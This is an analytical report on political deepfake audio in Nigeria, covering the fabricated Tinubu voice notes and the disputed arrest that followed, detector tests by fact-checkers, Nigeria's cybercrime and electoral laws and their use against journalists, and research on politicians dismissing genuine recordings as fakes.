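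Analysts can compare the voice with genuine recordings of the same person. In a Bolivian case, experts made their own AI clone of the businessman Marcelo Claure and compared it with the suspect audio. In the Morales case, a native Spanish linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of the speech and helped confirm that the recording was authentic. Such work takes time and requires plenty of genuine speech, which is easy to find for a president but not for a State House of Assembly candidate. Analysts also have to rule out a human impersonator, because an AI detector could correctly identify the voice as human even if the recording is a fraud.

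## The faked recording of President Tinubu and the arrest that followed

On 27 May 2026 a video spread online in which President Tinubu seemed to admit, in leaked WhatsApp voice notes, that he was letting insecurity continue because it helped his party raise money. His office called the audio a fabrication. Eight days later his spokesman announced that police had arrested a man named Ifechukwu Dennis in Benin City, after first accusing someone else.

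### How the video was put together

The video seemed to come from the social media activist Martins Otse, known online as VeryDarkMan or VDM. On 26 May, VDM had posted a real video on Instagram in which he answered a content creator who said his necklace was a charm. He then played an old campaign clip of Tinubu telling people not to vote for him a second time if he failed to provide electricity. ICIR's *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored 'Tinubu audio'* reports that an unidentified person kept the opening of this video and replaced the campaign clip with the fabricated audio.

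VDM's introduction to the campaign clip made the switch easy because it would suit almost any damaging recording of the president. He had said the clip would show whether Tinubu's supporters had let someone "cook" their minds, according to bbcinsight.pages.dev's *Presidency announce arrest of suspect wey allegedly dey behind Tinubu AI-generated audio* (2026), apparently a copy of a BBC News Pidgin report.

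The forger may have faked some of VDM's words too. News Central TV's *Onanuga Seeks Legal Action Against VDM* reports that VDM claimed a former senator from the ruling party had shared the leaked audio. The fact-checkers' descriptions of his original video do not mention this claim. If News Central heard it in the clip, the forger must have cloned VDM's voice or taken the words from another recording.

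The three voice notes last 68 seconds in total. Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) transcribes them. In the first, the speaker says he is winning the election and doesn't care what is happening. In the second, he says he asked Peter Obi the week before to step down, and that he will make insecurity affect the South-East, Obi's home region, more. In the third, he asks how his party would raise election funds if he stopped the insecurity.

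A TikTok account called RATEL TV posted the video with the caption "Listen to this Tinubu leaked voice note". By 29 May the post had only 211 likes and 25 shares, but copies had reached Facebook, X and WhatsApp. A WhatsApp copy that a reader sent to Dubawa showed the name of a different TikTok account. That account did not belong to VDM, but all six of its videos were of him. The fake was not among them. Nobody has established publicly which of the two accounts posted the fake first.

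### The accusation against VeryDarkMan

An X user, @Pious_minister, shared the RATEL TV video and asked how anyone could believe the voice was Tinubu's. But the user assumed that VDM had made the video, and accused him of exploiting the emotions of Igbo people, who are the majority in the South-East. Bayo Onanuga, the president's Special Adviser on Information and Strategy, responded to the post on X on 27 May, writing that VDM "needs to face the weight of the law" as the "conveyor and disseminator" of a fake audio.

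So the clip had reached the presidency through someone who was not fooled by the voice. Onanuga was right that the audio was fake but wrong about who had posted it. Checking VDM's Instagram page would have revealed the mistake, while even a perfect deepfake detector would not have. VDM's lawyers, Deji Adeyanju & Partners, made the same complaint and asked the security agencies to find the real source.

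Sources still disagree about VDM's part. The first report by the International Centre for Investigative Reporting (ICIR), *Presidency threatens legal action against VDM over alleged Tinubu audio*, said that he had played the recording and asked his followers to judge whether it was real. Development Diaries' *Nigeria Wants to Fight AI Deepfakes Before 2027* and OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* say he shared it. Even TVC News' *Creator of fake Tinubu audio on state of nation arrested*, which reports Dennis's arrest, repeats the claim.

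The evidence strongly favours VDM. FactCheckHub, which published its findings jointly with ICIR, located his original video, and it contained the electricity clip and no fabricated audio. Dubawa found the same, and also searched his Instagram and Facebook pages for related posts from the previous 72 hours. He could have deleted a second video before anyone looked, but nobody appears to have produced a copy from his accounts. The reports that blame him seem to rely on the edited clip, which the forger had designed to look like his. ICIR changed its account after the check. The OECD entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so the entry should not count as independent evidence.

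(ICIR's later report dates Onanuga's accusation to 28 May. But VDM mentioned in his reply that it was Children's Day, which Nigeria celebrates on 27 May.)

VDM refused to defend himself over the clip and said only stupid people would believe it. He asked why Onanuga had not commented on the kidnapping of teachers and pupils in Oyo State. According to BBC Pidgin, Onanuga later realised that VDM had not added the audio, but did not correct himself on social media. A lawyer asked the presidency to discipline Onanuga, according to Premium Times' *Lawyer asks presidency to sanction Onanuga for linking fake Tinubu audio*.

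### How fact-checkers tested the audio

Proof that someone had doctored VDM's video did not show that the voice notes were fake, because a forger could have inserted a genuine leak. The presidency's denial didn't settle the question either, because a president caught in such a recording would probably deny it even if it were real.

Dubawa appears to be the only organisation that published detector results. Its checkers first compared the voice notes with two recent speeches by Tinubu. The speech in the notes was fast and smooth, without his usual pauses and breaths. In the second note, the voice broke off mid-word, at "he re…", and continued in a different tone and pitch.

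They then ran each note through a detector made by the company Hiya, which scores authenticity out of 100. A high score means the recording is probably genuine. They also tested the two speeches, which few fact-checkers do.

| Recording | Authenticity score |
|---|---|
| First voice note (23 seconds) | 45 |
| Second voice note (25 seconds) | 2 |
| Third voice note (20 seconds) | 48 |
| Tinubu's Eid message, from Channels TV | 97 |
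| Tinubu's speech at his party's primaries, from TVC | 77 |

The scores of 45 and 48 would mean very little without the speeches for comparison. The most convincing voice note and the less convincing genuine speech scored 29 points apart. The comparison is not quite fair, because the speeches came from television channels, while the voice notes had been played inside a video that people then copied between apps. A better control would have been a genuine voice note from Tinubu, or the same speeches played on a phone, recorded and uploaded to TikTok.

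A second tool, Deepfake Voice Detection, gave the whole soundtrack an authenticity score of 25% and labelled it a "potential deepfake". This is weaker evidence than it seems because the soundtrack presumably included VDM's voice as well as the one imitating Tinubu, so the score does not apply to the voice notes alone. The tool also flagged "unnatural pauses", whereas Dubawa's checkers had been suspicious because they heard no pauses.

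The recording is still almost certainly fake. The second note did very badly in the test and contains an audible cut, and nobody has said who received the notes from Tinubu or how they leaked. A president is also unlikely to confess to so much in 68 seconds. The evidence that AI, rather than a human mimic, made the voice is somewhat weaker and comes mainly from the detectors and the missing breaths.

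Neither the police nor the presidency appears to have published a test of the audio. If the police already had the software they described in November, this would have been an obvious chance to show its results.

### The arrest of Ifechukwu Dennis

A content creator seems to have traced the video before the police did. TheNigeriaLawyer (2026) reports that Femi Folorunsho, who calls himself Femi Unfiltered, linked it to the RATEL TV account and to Dennis, a young man in Benin City. TVC News describes a video of almost 12 minutes, apparently showing the same investigation, in which a "tech expert" followed the clip from X to Facebook and then to TikTok.

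Security operatives reportedly arrested Dennis at his workplace on 4 June. Agbo (2026) reported in *Suspect behind fake presidential voice recordings arrested* that Onanuga announced the arrest that evening, writing that the Inspector-General's "crack team" had arrested the man "who originated the fake voice". Onanuga added that the police would issue a statement, but they had not yet done so when Nwokwu (2026) covered the arrest for Leadership in *Police Arrest Suspect Behind AI-Generated ‘Tinubu Audio’ On South-East Insecurity*. Many of the first reports therefore relied on a social media post by the president's spokesman, even where the headline said the police had identified the culprit.

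Rubyjeana, in *Police Arrest Suspect Over Alleged AI Voice Note Impersonating Tinubu*, cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who alleged that Dennis had "created or distributed" the recording. They were less certain than Onanuga, who had said outright that Dennis originated it. They also said a technology expert helping the authorities had traced the audio.

If that expert was Folorunsho, he did not see himself as part of a police operation. He said he was disturbed that the police had apparently used his early findings without checking them. According to Folorunsho, Dennis contacted him after the first video went viral and showed him evidence that Dennis had only downloaded and reposted the clip. The source was supposedly a larger, anonymous page that impersonated VDM. Folorunsho said this page seemed to use AI content to send people to a platform called Card Cosmic through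 an affiliate code, which normally earns its owner a commission on new customers.

Dennis's parents also say he spread the video but did not make it, according to BusinessDay, which cites a video clip. VDM called him "also innocent".

Dennis and his parents have an obvious reason to say this, and the evidence that persuaded Folorunsho is not public. But the story is plausible. Days before the arrest, Dubawa had found a second TikTok account that posed as VDM and whose name appeared on a copy of the fake. It is unclear whether this is the page Folorunsho meant.

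The police could probably settle the matter without a deepfake detector. TikTok should have records of when each account uploaded the video. If Dennis made it, his phone or computer might contain the three voice notes as separate files, or an unfinished edit, and a voice-cloning service might have a record of his account. If he only reposted it, his phone might contain a finished copy downloaded from the other page. The police could also ask Card Cosmic who owned the affiliate code, which might show that the forger wanted commissions and had little interest in the election.

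### What has happened since

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) notes that, under section 35(4) of Nigeria's constitution, the police should generally bring an arrested person before a court within 48 hours. Dennis's 48 hours would have ended around 6 June. Pulse Nigeria's *‘Banditry is a structured plan to keep the nation in fear’* (2026) reported on 5 June that the police had not released any charges. Folorunsho said he had engaged lawyers to visit security facilities in Abuja and work for Dennis's release.

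Searches of news sites found no later report that Dennis had been charged, brought to court or released. The national press could easily have missed a minor court hearing, so he may have been charged or freed since. There is also no sign that anyone has prosecuted VDM. Dennis is probably the suspect on the July police list whom officers accused over false audio of Tinubu.

Without a charge sheet, the public can't tell whether the police accuse Dennis of making the fake or only of sharing it. Development Diaries argues that Nigerian law does not clearly separate the two, and that treating them alike could punish people who shared a recording they believed was real. Taken literally, Onanuga's phrase "conveyor and disseminator" would also cover @Pious_minister, who shared the video to call it fake, and Onanuga himself, who quoted a post containing it.

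### The presidency's reasons and its critics

Onanuga first complained that the recording could mislead the public and damage "the image of the President", according to Arise News' *Onanuga Seeks Prosecution Of VDM Over Alleged Fake Tinubu Audio*. The president's office also gave a broader reason in a statement quoted in TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026), warning that "desperate actors" would spread falsehoods before the elections to divide Nigerians for political gain.

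That worry is reasonable, because a recording in which the president promises to direct violence at one region could cause serious trouble, and Nwokwu wrote that many social media users at first thought this one was authentic.

Deterrence was another aim. On the day of Dennis's arrest, Onanuga announced that police had also arrested someone over an alarming post about security in Abuja. He said this sent a "clear message" that reckless social media users "won't go scot free", according to ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency*.

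Many people replied by asking about kidnappers. Armed groups were holding schoolchildren from Oyo and Borno states at the time, and some bandits had posted their own videos. Nwokwu (2026), in *‘What About Kidnappers On TikTok?’*, quoted one commenter who complained that police had caught Dennis "before the bandits posting videos on TikTok". Pulse Nigeria noted that others praised the arrest, though many of them also wanted police to act as quickly against violent criminals.

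The comparison is a little unfair, because it is much easier to arrest a man at work, after a content creator has publicly named him, than to rescue hostages from an armed group in a forest. But this also makes the arrest weaker evidence of what the police can do. They found a suspect within eight days, apparently with a lot of outside help, and it is still not clear that he made the recording.

The critics have a stronger case on impartiality. Tinubu was the target of the fake, he is a candidate in the election, and he appoints the Inspector-General whose officers made the arrest. His spokesman named one man as the offender without checking, then named another before the police had said anything. The journalists who heard Disu promise in November that the police would stay neutral had reason to remember this case. Police impartiality here would be easier to judge if the police had announced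 the arrest themselves, said what they thought Dennis had done, and explained how they had ruled out the other account.

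## The law police can use and its record against journalists

The police have not said publicly which law they think Ifechukwu Dennis broke, but the most likely is section 24 of the 2015 Cybercrimes Act, which Nigeria amended in 2024. Police have used the Act against dozens of journalists. None of the cases described below involved a deepfake.

### What section 24 prohibits

The original section 24(1) made it a crime to send a grossly offensive, pornographic, indecent, obscene or menacing message over a computer network. It also covered messages that the sender knew to be false and sent to cause annoyance, insult, hatred, "needless anxiety" or other kinds of upset. *Cyberstalking in Nigeria* (Nwafor, 2024) quotes the text, which set a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a ₦7 million fine.

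The 2024 amendment removed most of this. According to CPJ's *3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform*, the subsection now covers pornographic messages and knowingly false messages sent to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. The maximum prison term is still three years. Rebecca Etusi, a technology lawyer quoted in Orimemi's *BLIND SPOT* (2025), gives the wording with "and" instead of "or" before the threat to life. If she is right, prosecutors have to prove both, which would be difficult if a fake caused unrest but put nobody's life at risk.

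Etusi thinks the offence is broad enough to cover AI content, although it does not mention AI. It would fit someone who fabricates a video of a massacre to provoke reprisals, but would be much harder to apply to a forger who wanted money or laughs. One content creator suspects that whoever faked the Tinubu recording was only after affiliate commissions. If so, a court might find that the forger did not intend to cause disorder.

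Section 24(2)(a), which the amendment left unchanged, carries a much heavier penalty of up to ten years in prison or a ₦25 million fine. It applies to anyone who knowingly sends a message to bully, threaten or harass another person, if the message puts someone in fear of death, violence or bodily harm. The message does not have to be false, so an accurate article or a genuine recording can lead to a charge if the complainant says it frightened him.

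### Other offences

Cyber Policy Portal's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, Etc) Act, 2015* (2015) also lists computer-related forgery (section 13) and identity theft and impersonation (section 22). Section 13 covers entering or altering data so that others will take false data as genuine, and the 2015 penalty was at least three years in prison or a fine of at least ₦7 million. Section 22 includes fraudulently impersonating someone to gain an advantage or to put that person at a disadvantage, and the 2015 maximum was five years in prison. A cloned voice seems to fit both sections. But Etusi said section 13 mostly addresses older kinds of digital fraud, and that stretching it to AI content was unlikely to work in court.

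Nigeria also has two general criminal laws. The Criminal Code generally applies in the south, and the Penal Code in the north and Abuja. Both make defamation a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Section 59 of the Criminal Code prohibits false reports likely to alarm the public.

The offences closest to election fakes are in the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Electoral Act, 2026* (2026), which replaced the 2022 Act in February.

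| Offence | Must the message be false? | What else prosecutors must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrimes Act, s. 24(1)(b) | Yes | The sender knew it was false and meant to cause disorder or a threat to life | Up to 3 years or ₦7 million |
| Cybercrimes Act, s. 24(2)(a) | No | The sender bullied, threatened or harassed someone, and the message caused fear of violence | Up to 10 years or ₦25 million |
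| Criminal Code, s. 59 | Yes | The publisher knew or had reason to believe it was false, and it was likely to alarm the public | Up to 3 years |
| Penal Code, s. 393 | Yes | The publisher intended to harm someone's reputation | Up to 2 years, a fine, or both |
| Electoral Act, s. 127(b): a candidate's withdrawal | Yes | The publisher knew it was false or did not care | Up to 6 months, ₦200,000, or both |
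| Electoral Act, s. 127(c): a candidate's character or conduct | Yes | The publisher had no reasonable grounds to believe it, and it was calculated to affect the candidate's chances | Up to 6 months, ₦200,000, or both |
| Electoral Act, s. 124(4): election results | False, or different from the signed certificate | For a false result, the publisher knew it was false | 4 years |
| Electoral Act, s. 132(c): tricking voters | Not necessarily | A "fraudulent device or contrivance" hindered or influenced someone's vote | 3 years or ₦2 million |

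Section 127(b) fits the fake withdrawal notice that circulated before the 2022 Ekiti election, and section 127(c) fits a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. The maximum fine for either is only about $150, but that is twice the ₦100,000 fine that TechCabal's *Road to 2027* gives for false statements about a candidate's character under the 2022 Act. Section 132(c) could apply to the fabricated messages about moved polling units.

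Read literally, the wording on results could mean four years in prison for someone who publishes, in good faith, a figure that differs from the signed certificate. The newsroom that put the wrong state's name on its 2023 figures could have faced prosecution under it.

Section 100 bans circulating material for or against a party or candidate on polling day or in the 24 hours before it, whether or not the material is true. Offenders face a fine of at least ₦3 million, six months in prison, or both. The minimum fine for a truthful campaign post in that period is therefore 15 times the maximum fine for a deepfake that smears a candidate.

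Neither the Electoral Act's campaign rules nor its list of electoral offences mentions AI or deepfakes. Orimemi found no clause on them in the Cybercrimes Act either.

### Making, sharing and believing a fake

Section 24(1) punishes sending, so someone who clones a politician's voice and keeps the file on his laptop has not broken it. He may break it by posting the clip or getting someone else to post it. Anyone who shares the clip commits the same offence as the maker if he knows it is fake and wants to cause disorder or danger. Forwarding it in the belief that it is real is not an offence under this subsection, even if it causes harm.

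Other laws give less protection to people who believe the false material they share. Under section 127(c) of the Electoral Act, an honest belief must rest on reasonable grounds, and a voice note from an unknown source may not provide them. Section 59 of the Criminal Code is stricter, because someone who did not know that a report was false has a defence only if he can prove that he took reasonable steps to check it before publishing, and very few people check a voice note before forwarding it to a family WhatsApp group.

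Police will also find it hard to argue that an ordinary listener should have known a clip was fake if they needed special software to recognise it themselves. A prompt public warning would make later cases easier to prove, because people who shared the clip after seeing the warning could less easily claim they believed it.

### Where a detector's result would fit

A detector's result could help prove that a message was false, but not that the sender knew this or wanted to cause disorder. Police would look for evidence of knowledge or intent in the sender's private messages. For a charge under section 24(2)(a), they might not need the detector.

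Proving that something was faked may not prove that its message was false. A defence lawyer could argue, for example, that the Ekiti image of a queue of vote sellers only exaggerated a real practice.

To use the result in court, prosecutors would have to satisfy the Evidence Act 2011. Section 84 requires them to show that the computer that produced a document was working properly and was regularly used for that kind of task. A responsible person normally certifies this in writing. Section 68 allows people with special skill to give opinions on scientific questions, so prosecutors would probably also call an expert to explain the score. Their case would be stronger if police had kept the file as they first received it and recorded everyone who had handled it since.

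The defence could then question the expert about test details the police have not published, such as the error rate on genuine Nigerian recordings. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Many police stations could not produce such evidence in 2025. One officer told Orimemi that most of his colleagues did not understand what AI was and that "all we have is pen and paper". Another, at the state criminal investigation department in Lagos, said that investigators often paid for their own work and relied on free tools. Neither officer is described as working for the national cybercrime centre, which may be better equipped. The force may also have bought software since then.

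### The court rulings and the 2024 amendment

Nigerian and regional judges have disagreed about section 24. In 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld section 24(1) against a challenge by the lawyer Solomon Okedara. Nwafor writes that the judges found the offence clearly defined and accepted its limit on free expression as necessary to protect public safety, order and morality.

The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that includes Nigeria, reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. It accepted that the section had legitimate aims, but held that people could interpret a phrase such as "grossly offensive" in different ways and that the restrictions were disproportionate. It also held that criminal defamation laws should allow truth as a defence. The court ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend the section.

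A second ruling in 2022 again directed Nigeria to amend the law to prevent its arbitrary use, according to *Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained* (2026), a CPJ statement republished by allAfrica.

President Tinubu signed the amendment in February 2024. The stated purpose in the National Assembly's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) was to add words "inadvertently omitted" from the original law. The amendment also removed "annoyance" and "insult" as grounds for prison, a change that the stated purpose does not cover.

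The change was an improvement because a journalist can no longer go to prison under section 24(1) just for annoying someone. Nwafor still considers "breakdown of law and order" vague enough for officials to interpret as they like. More seriously, the amendment left section 24(2)(a) intact, so prosecutors who can't use the narrower offence can turn to one with a maximum sentence more than three times as long.

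### Journalists detained in 2025

CPJ documented three detentions between August and October 2025.

The first was Azuka Francisca Ogujiuba, the publisher of Media Room Hub, whom police in Abuja arrested twice in August for publishing a court injunction about a disputed land sale. They held her for five hours the first time and three days the second. Police released her on 11 August after friends intervened and she took down the article and wrote an apology.

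On 9 September, Sodeeq Atanda, a reporter for the Foundation for Investigative Journalism (FIJ), answered a police summons in Ekiti State. A university vice-chancellor had complained about FIJ's reporting of sexual harassment allegations. Officers held Atanda for 11 hours on allegations that included cyberbullying, criminal defamation and blackmail, then released him without charge. The state police spokesman said the constitution allowed officers to invite journalists for questioning.

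On 18 September, police detained Tega Oghenedoro, who publishes the news site Secret Reporters under the name Fejiro Oliver. They took him from his Abuja office and flew him to Asaba, in Delta State. Prosecutors charged him on 3 October over Facebook posts that accused the state governor of incompetence and rigging, and a senator of stealing. A court granted him bail on 16 October, but he could not provide the required ₦15 million bond with two guarantors. The next day prosecutors added two defamation charges. He was still in custody when CPJ published its report in November.

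The governor's spokesman told CPJ that the governor had made no complaint, but the charge sheet said he had given police a statement.

### Cases in 2026

Security officers took Stanley Ugagbe, another Secret Reporters journalist, from a taxi in Abuja on 1 July 2026, and the police released him without charge on 6 July, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Jails Journalist for 2 Months Pending Trial Over Corruption Reporting* (2026), also a CPJ statement. They released him from their National Cybercrime Centre, which also runs the election desks. In allAfrica's *CJID Condemns Abduction, Illegal Detention of Journalist Stanley Ugabe By the Police* (2026), CJID accused the centre's officers of abduction, secret detention and torture.

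On 14 July, prosecutors charged Ugagbe and Oliver with six offences over a story about alleged corruption and infidelity by a central bank executive. The judge postponed Ugagbe's bail application until 21 September and sent him to prison. One charge, under section 24(2)(c), accused the two men of harming the executive's reputation. As quoted by Nwafor, that provision covers threats, including threats to someone's reputation, made to extort money or anything else of value. CPJ's summary of the charges does not mention extortion.

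The other main case began with FIJ articles from late 2023 and early 2024 about spending by the office of Adejoke Orelope-Adefulire, a presidential aide. One article alleged that her office had paid a restaurant ₦147 million to build classrooms, according to ThisDay's *Cybercrimes Act as Weapon Against Journalism* (2026). She complained to the police, who arrested the reporter Daniel Ojukwu on 1 May 2024 and released him on 10 May. His lawyer told Shibayan (2026), in *Nigerian court orders journalist kept in custody over report*, that police had filed charges in September 2024 but FIJ had learned of them only recently.

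On 10 November 2026, two days before the Rio Times reported the police claims about deepfakes, a federal judge in Abuja sent Ojukwu to prison to await a bail hearing. allAfrica's *Nigerian Court Detains Journalist Daniel Ojukwu On Cybercrime Charges* (2026) reports that he and FIJ's founder, Fisayo Soyombo, initially faced 12 counts, including criminal defamation. On 30 November, prosecutors reduced these to five, all under section 24(2)(a), alleging that the articles put Orelope-Adefulire in fear of death, violence or bodily harm. The only count that names Soyombo concerns a year-end review by another FIJ journalist.

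Soyombo came to court voluntarily on 1 December, and the judge sent him to prison too. Ojukwu collapsed during the hearing. The judge said she did not consider bail before hearing witnesses, and adjourned until 8 December. Both men have pleaded not guilty. By 4 December, two press groups were demanding their release (Daniel, 2026, *CCIJ, CENOZO demand release of detained FIJ journalists Soyombo, Ojukwu*).

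CPJ identified Muiz Banire in November as Orelope-Adefulire's lawyer and in December as a lead prosecution counsel. He said that the journalists should show that what they had published was correct. That would be a reasonable demand in a libel suit, but the defamation counts have been dropped, and the remaining charges do not require the court to decide whether the articles were true. Banire also told CPJ that the journalists could sue for damages if the court acquitted them.

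These dates make Inspector-General Disu's promises harder to believe. His predecessors may have been responsible for the original charges, but prosecutors filed the new version six days after he told journalists their work was not a crime. He outlined his measures to protect press freedom the day after Soyombo went to prison.

CPJ said in December that the authorities had detained or charged at least 15 journalists under the Act since the amendment, and that at least 25 had faced prosecution in the nearly nine years before it. The 15 include people whom police never charged, so the figures do not prove that prosecutions have become more frequent, but the amendment clearly did not end them.

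### The argument for tougher laws

INEC has warned that AI disinformation is a major threat to the credibility of the 2027 elections, according to the OECD's *INEC Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation Threat to 2027 Nigerian Elections* (2026). Oyeyemi reported that in April 2026 the journalist and activist Abdullahi Haruna Haruspice called on the government to criminalise making or spreading fake AI content, and to treat AI-generated blackmail as cyber-terrorism.

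The best argument for acting early is that misinformation spreads quickly. Fatimah Quadri of FactCheckHub told TechCabal that it often travels faster than corrections. If a fake video shows one community attacking another, people could die before a fact-checker finds the original footage, and a civil suit months later would not help them.

But the amended section 24(1) already covers someone who knowingly spreads such a video to start violence. A broader offence would mainly extend the law to people who were joking, careless or mistaken. An arrest also leaves copies of the video online, and police took eight days to arrest a suspect over the Tinubu recording. A denial and a takedown request in the first few hours would usually do more good.

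Critics also doubt that officials would limit new powers to dangerous fakes. ThisDay argues that officials already turn to the police when they could reply to a story or sue for libel. Naro Omo-Osagie of the digital rights group Access Now told Orimemi that it would be "very dangerous" to expand the Cybercrimes Act without fixing its existing problems. In the cases above, police used a cyberstalking law against reporters who had written about public money, which supports her warning.

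### Bills before the National Assembly

No bill that specifically criminalises deepfakes appears to have made progress. In August 2025, Facebook users claimed that parliament had passed a new "Cybercrimes Act 2025", but allAfrica's *No, Nigeria Has Not Passed a New Cybercrimes Law in 2025* found that it had not.

A bill on the website of Nigeria's National Assembly would prohibit transmitting false statements and provide for measures against bots and coordinated fake accounts. It would come closer to covering phone farms than any offence in the table, but there is no sign that it has become law. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill covers AI agents and electronic records. Its sponsors expected the president to sign it in November 2025, but the Senate was still "nearing passage" in June 2026, according to NALTF's *Senate, NDPC Collaborate to Strengthen Digital Infrastructure*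 (2026).

Another bill, HB 2740, would limit police powers. It passed its first reading in the House of Representatives in April 2026 and would send disputes over reputation or alleged falsehood in public-interest publications to the civil courts. Only the courts could decide whether a message is false under the Act, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Lawmakers Move to Amend Cybercrime Law, Seek Protection for Journalists*. Police could still offer a detector's result as evidence, but could not treat it as conclusive.

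The bill may go too far in protecting publishers, because it would require civil remedies even where a publication demonstrably threatens someone's life. A person who released a dangerous fake could claim to be publishing in the public interest, and judges would have to decide whether that protected them. A first reading only formally introduces a bill, so Nigeria will almost certainly vote in January under the existing law.

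### The Philippine rules

The Philippines put more of the responsibility on candidates for its May 2025 elections. TechCabal reports that its election commission required them to disclose AI use in campaign materials and treated deepfakes as an electoral offence.

A disclosure rule is easier to enforce fairly than section 24, because it only requires proof that a campaign used AI and failed to say so. Nobody has to prove that a video was meant to cause disorder or decide whether its message was true. If a detector flagged an unlabelled video, the commission could ask the campaign for the original footage before anyone called the police. Campaigns could also use AI for translation or animation without breaking the law, as long as they disclosed it.

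The rule would not have helped with the two AI images in Ekiti, because nobody has linked them to a candidate. Campaigns could also let supporters post deepfakes from anonymous accounts, so Nigeria would still need fact-checkers and cooperation from the platforms.

INEC could probably introduce a similar rule without waiting for parliament. Section 99 of the Electoral Act already requires candidates and parties to follow the commission's campaign regulations. But the penalties in that section apply only to unfair allocation of media time, so a candidate who hid his use of AI might face no punishment under it.

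## Recordings that politicians say are fake

Politicians can pass off genuine recordings as fakes, and this becomes easier as more people learn what AI can do. Researchers call the support they keep this way the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. In a Deutsche Welle article republished by allAfrica, Akintunde Babatunde, CJID's executive director, said in November that "the deeper danger" was that people might doubt authentic information because they know convincing fakes are possible.

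Nigerian politicians have been calling recordings fake for years. In a 2024 *Q&A* published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, the fact-checker Hannah Ajakaiye listed three denials that she considered false. A former state governor said that a video of him receiving bribes was manipulated. Tinubu's media team said the same about a clip of him struggling to get a word out at a town hall meeting, and so did Obi about a leaked conversation with a well-known pastor. Ajakaiye did not describe any tests of these recordings. Peoples Gazette, which published the Obi recording, stood by it but suspended the reporter over his conduct online, according to Prime Business Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives*.

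Such denials are believable partly because some are true. Ajakaiye also mentioned a doctored video of Tinubu facing criticism for an incoherent answer at Chatham House, a research institute in London. Reuters debunked the video.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of an insensitive or embarrassing remark that one of four former politicians had really made. Most read about it, but 3,467 were assigned to watch a clip of about ten seconds instead.

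In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no reply from the politician or an invented reply that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and combined the answers into one index.

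Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table shows how much support rose compared with no reply, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Politician's reply | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
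| Opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the remark said they would not support the politician. That share fell to between 32% and 34% when he claimed the story was false. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

The false claims mostly failed when the evidence was on video, probably because people find it hard to disbelieve what they have watched. The wording may also have mattered, since saying that someone made a deepfake is a bigger claim than saying that a story is misleading.

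The one exception came just after the 2022 American elections, when partisan feeling was high. People were also more familiar with deepfakes by then, and only 8% had never heard of them, down from 22% in the first experiment. The researchers could not tell whether partisan feeling or familiarity explained the exception. If it was familiarity, denying a genuine video may work better today, because AI video has become far more common and convincing since 2022.

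Another experiment compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a flat denial. The claim won more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its small advantage over the flat denial could have been due to chance. The result leaves open whether talk of fakes has made denial more effective than it was before deepfakes existed.

In the experiment that tested a fact-check, the false claim raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain disappeared when participants also read a statement rejecting the claim. This is weak evidence that fact-checks help, because the original gain was so small.

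None of the experiments used audio-only recordings, the form many Nigerian leaks take. The participants were also Americans judging politicians who had left office. Nigerian voters in January will be judging candidates they may love or hate, and will probably hear denials from friends as well as from the candidates.

### The Atiku recording of 2023

On 24 February 2023, the day before the presidential election, an audio recording spread on Twitter and WhatsApp in which three leading members of the PDP seemed to plan to rig the vote. The voices supposedly belonged to Atiku Abubakar, the party's candidate; Ifeanyi Okowa, his running mate; and Aminu Tambuwal, the governor of Sokoto State and campaign director. The first voice tells the others to "find any technology that will be used to make sure I emerge".

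Leadership (2023) reported that Atiku's spokesman, Phrank Shaibu, dismissed the recording as fake the same day. Ukaibe reported in *We Won’t Be Distracted By Fake Audio Of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal* that the party called it "simulated". They would have said this whether or not it was true, so the finding depends on two fact-checks.

In *FACT CHECK*, an article for the news site TheCable, Shibayan (2023) called the recording a deepfake. But he reported that someone had joined pieces of old speeches, which ordinary audio-editing software can do without AI. The conversation was incoherent, with unusual pauses and changes in background noise, and the voice that said "rig" belonged to none of the three men. CDD Fact Check also concluded that someone had assembled the recording from several audio files.

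Both checks relied partly on Deepware, an online detector. CDD Fact Check reported a result of "97% fake", and Shibayan wrote that the audio was "manipulated by over 90 percent", mistaking a confidence score for the share of the recording that was false. More seriously, Deepware's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the scanner looks for altered faces in video and does not check voices. The page is undated, so the product may have worked differently in 2023, but if it did not, the scores are worthless as evidence about the audio. CDD Fact Check refers at one point to "the video", so the checkers may have uploaded a version with pictures of the three men, in which case Deepware would have scored the faces.

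A third account conflicts with the first two. Ndubuisi Ekekwe, a technology expert, told Leadership that someone had cloned Atiku's voice with AI. The newspaper mentions irregularities in the recording but does not describe any test by Ekekwe. The faults Shibayan heard, especially the shifting background noise, fit spliced speeches better than a clone.

The recording is very probably fake, because listeners can hear its faults for themselves and nobody seems to have produced an original. It is much less certain that AI was used to make it. The fact-checkers' case would be far stronger if they had named the speeches that the pieces came from, so that anyone could compare them with the recording. Ajakaiye suggested that a rival campaign might have commissioned it, given its timing.

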